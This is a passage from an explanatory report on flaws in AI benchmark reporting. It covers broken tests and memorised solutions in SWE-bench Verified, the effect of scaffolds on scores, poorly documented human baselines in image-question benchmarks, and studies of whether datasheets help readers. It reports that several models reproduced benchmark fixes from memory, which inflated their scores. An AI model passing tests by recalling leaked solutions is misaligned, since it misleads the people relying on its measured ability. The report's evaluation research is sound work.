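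If none of the 82 tasks could be solved fairly, the highest score possible without cheating would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only about three percentage points for measuring improvement.

The second reason was that models had seen the solutions. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning reproduced details from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests required. Tests that reject good fixes can therefore lower a score while memorized fixes raise it, and readers can't tell from the total how far these errors cancel out.

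OpenAI warned of the risk of memorisation in its 2024 announcement, explaining that the tasks came from public code and were probably in the training data of models trained on internet text. It also advised against relying on this benchmark alone. Developers nevertheless used it as a standard measure for the next 18 months.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI found some memorised material there too, but much less. The 2026 audit is harder to check than the 2024 screening, because the post about the audit describes a few example tasks but doesn't list all 82.

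Even a score on the unchanged benchmark can mean different things. The research group Epoch AI uses only the 484 of the 500 tasks that work on its own computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now tags the benchmark "Flawed". A model that solves 387 tasks scores 80.0% out of 484 but 77.4% out of 500. In February 2026, Epoch AI also upgraded its scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands, so its scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

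The scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. A reader comparing two companies' scores should first check whether they used the same scaffold.

### Claims that a model beats people

Many benchmark papers include a human baseline, the score that people get on the same items. Companies use this score to claim that a model is better than people. The baseline comes from a small collection of human votes, so it needs the same documentation as the reference labels, but it usually gets much less.

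*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the papers behind 101 benchmarks that test models on questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, 28 reported one without saying how many people took part, and 21 reported both the baseline and the number of people. Only one paper stated a time limit for the participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The human tests may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers whether they were.

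To see how much these details matter, the team took 96 items from each of ten benchmarks and reduced each item to two possible answers. In the main study, 120 people answered them under four conditions. They saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, too short to move their eyes around it, or for as long as they liked. They saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it.

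| Image shown | Question first shown | Accuracy, all 960 items (two options) | Accuracy, 192 items (original options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% | 41.1% |
| 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7% | 41.5% |
| As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% | 51.0% |
| As long as they liked | Before the image | 81.0% | 57.8% |

The last column comes from a separate group of 33 people, who saw items from four of the benchmarks with all the original answer options. With two options, people scored 16 to 21 points higher on the same items, and models scored 18 to 26 points higher. A company that compared people on one format with a model on the other could therefore make either look much better than it would if both used the same format.

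Kang and colleagues also tested 20 models on the two-option items. Thirteen beat the people who had only a glimpse of the image, but six beat those who knew the question and could take their time. Whether the other seven are better or worse than people therefore depends on the conditions under which people answered, which almost no benchmark paper reports.

That comparison probably exaggerates the problem for existing baselines, because few benchmark makers would show people an image for 80 milliseconds. Baselines are more likely to differ in whether people see the question first, which raised scores by 5.2 points when people had unlimited time. A model that scored 78% would beat people who saw the question second (75.8%) but lose to people who saw it first (81.0%). Claims that a model has overtaken people often involve gaps of only a few points.

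Published human baselines can be far from what a new group of people achieves. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match captions to images, the published human score is 89.5%, and people in the new study scored 87.5% under the best conditions. The corresponding scores are 95.7% and 82.5% on MMVP, and 98.95% and 60.6% on V*, which tests finding small details in large images. Guessing between two options on V* would give a score of about 50%.

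These comparisons are rough because the new study used only a sample of each benchmark and changed the answer format. The new format should have made MMVP easier, because the published score counts a pair of questions as correct only if both answers are right.

Image size likely explains the V* result. People in the new study saw each image at a fixed size of at most 6.7 inches wide, so some details may have been too small to see. On one V* item, 13 of 14 models that read the image and question together answered correctly, but at most two of five people did under any condition. A model that scores above 60.6% on V* has beaten people who couldn't zoom in. V* is also the benchmark whose paper gave the screen resolution, but that detail alone was not enough for others to reproduce the score.

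Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, giving them as much time as they want, and using the same items, options and scoring for people and models. When small details matter, they recommend either letting people zoom in or labelling the score as limited by the display. They describe the resulting human score as a reference point, not the best that people can do. A reader can check a published claim against this list and discount it if the information is missing.

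### Whether documentation changes what readers do

All this assumes that people read the documentation and act on it. Karen Boyd tested part of that assumption in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). She gave 23 participants a machine learning problem and a dataset chosen because it raised ethical concerns, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also got a datasheet. They opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the 12 without one.

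This is direct evidence that a datasheet can help people notice problems, but the study was small and the dataset was certain to contain problems. Thinking aloud may also make people more careful than they would be at work. The participants were preparing to train a model, so the study doesn't show whether someone reading a benchmark score would look up the rater guidelines or change their mind after reading them.

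Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff from nine organisations (ten people, according to their abstract) about what they need from an evaluation report. Which details were essential and which were merely useful depended on the person's role, so the team built separate views of the same record for researchers and policy readers. The interviews recorded what people said they need, and they may not use every detail they asked for.

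The two benchmark cases suggest that specialists use documentation, at least once they suspect a problem. HLE's published review instructions helped explain the errors that FutureHouse found. But the industry still treated SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure after OpenAI warned about memorised solutions in 2024. Warnings may work better next to the score, as on Epoch AI's page, where a reader sees the word "Flawed" before the details.
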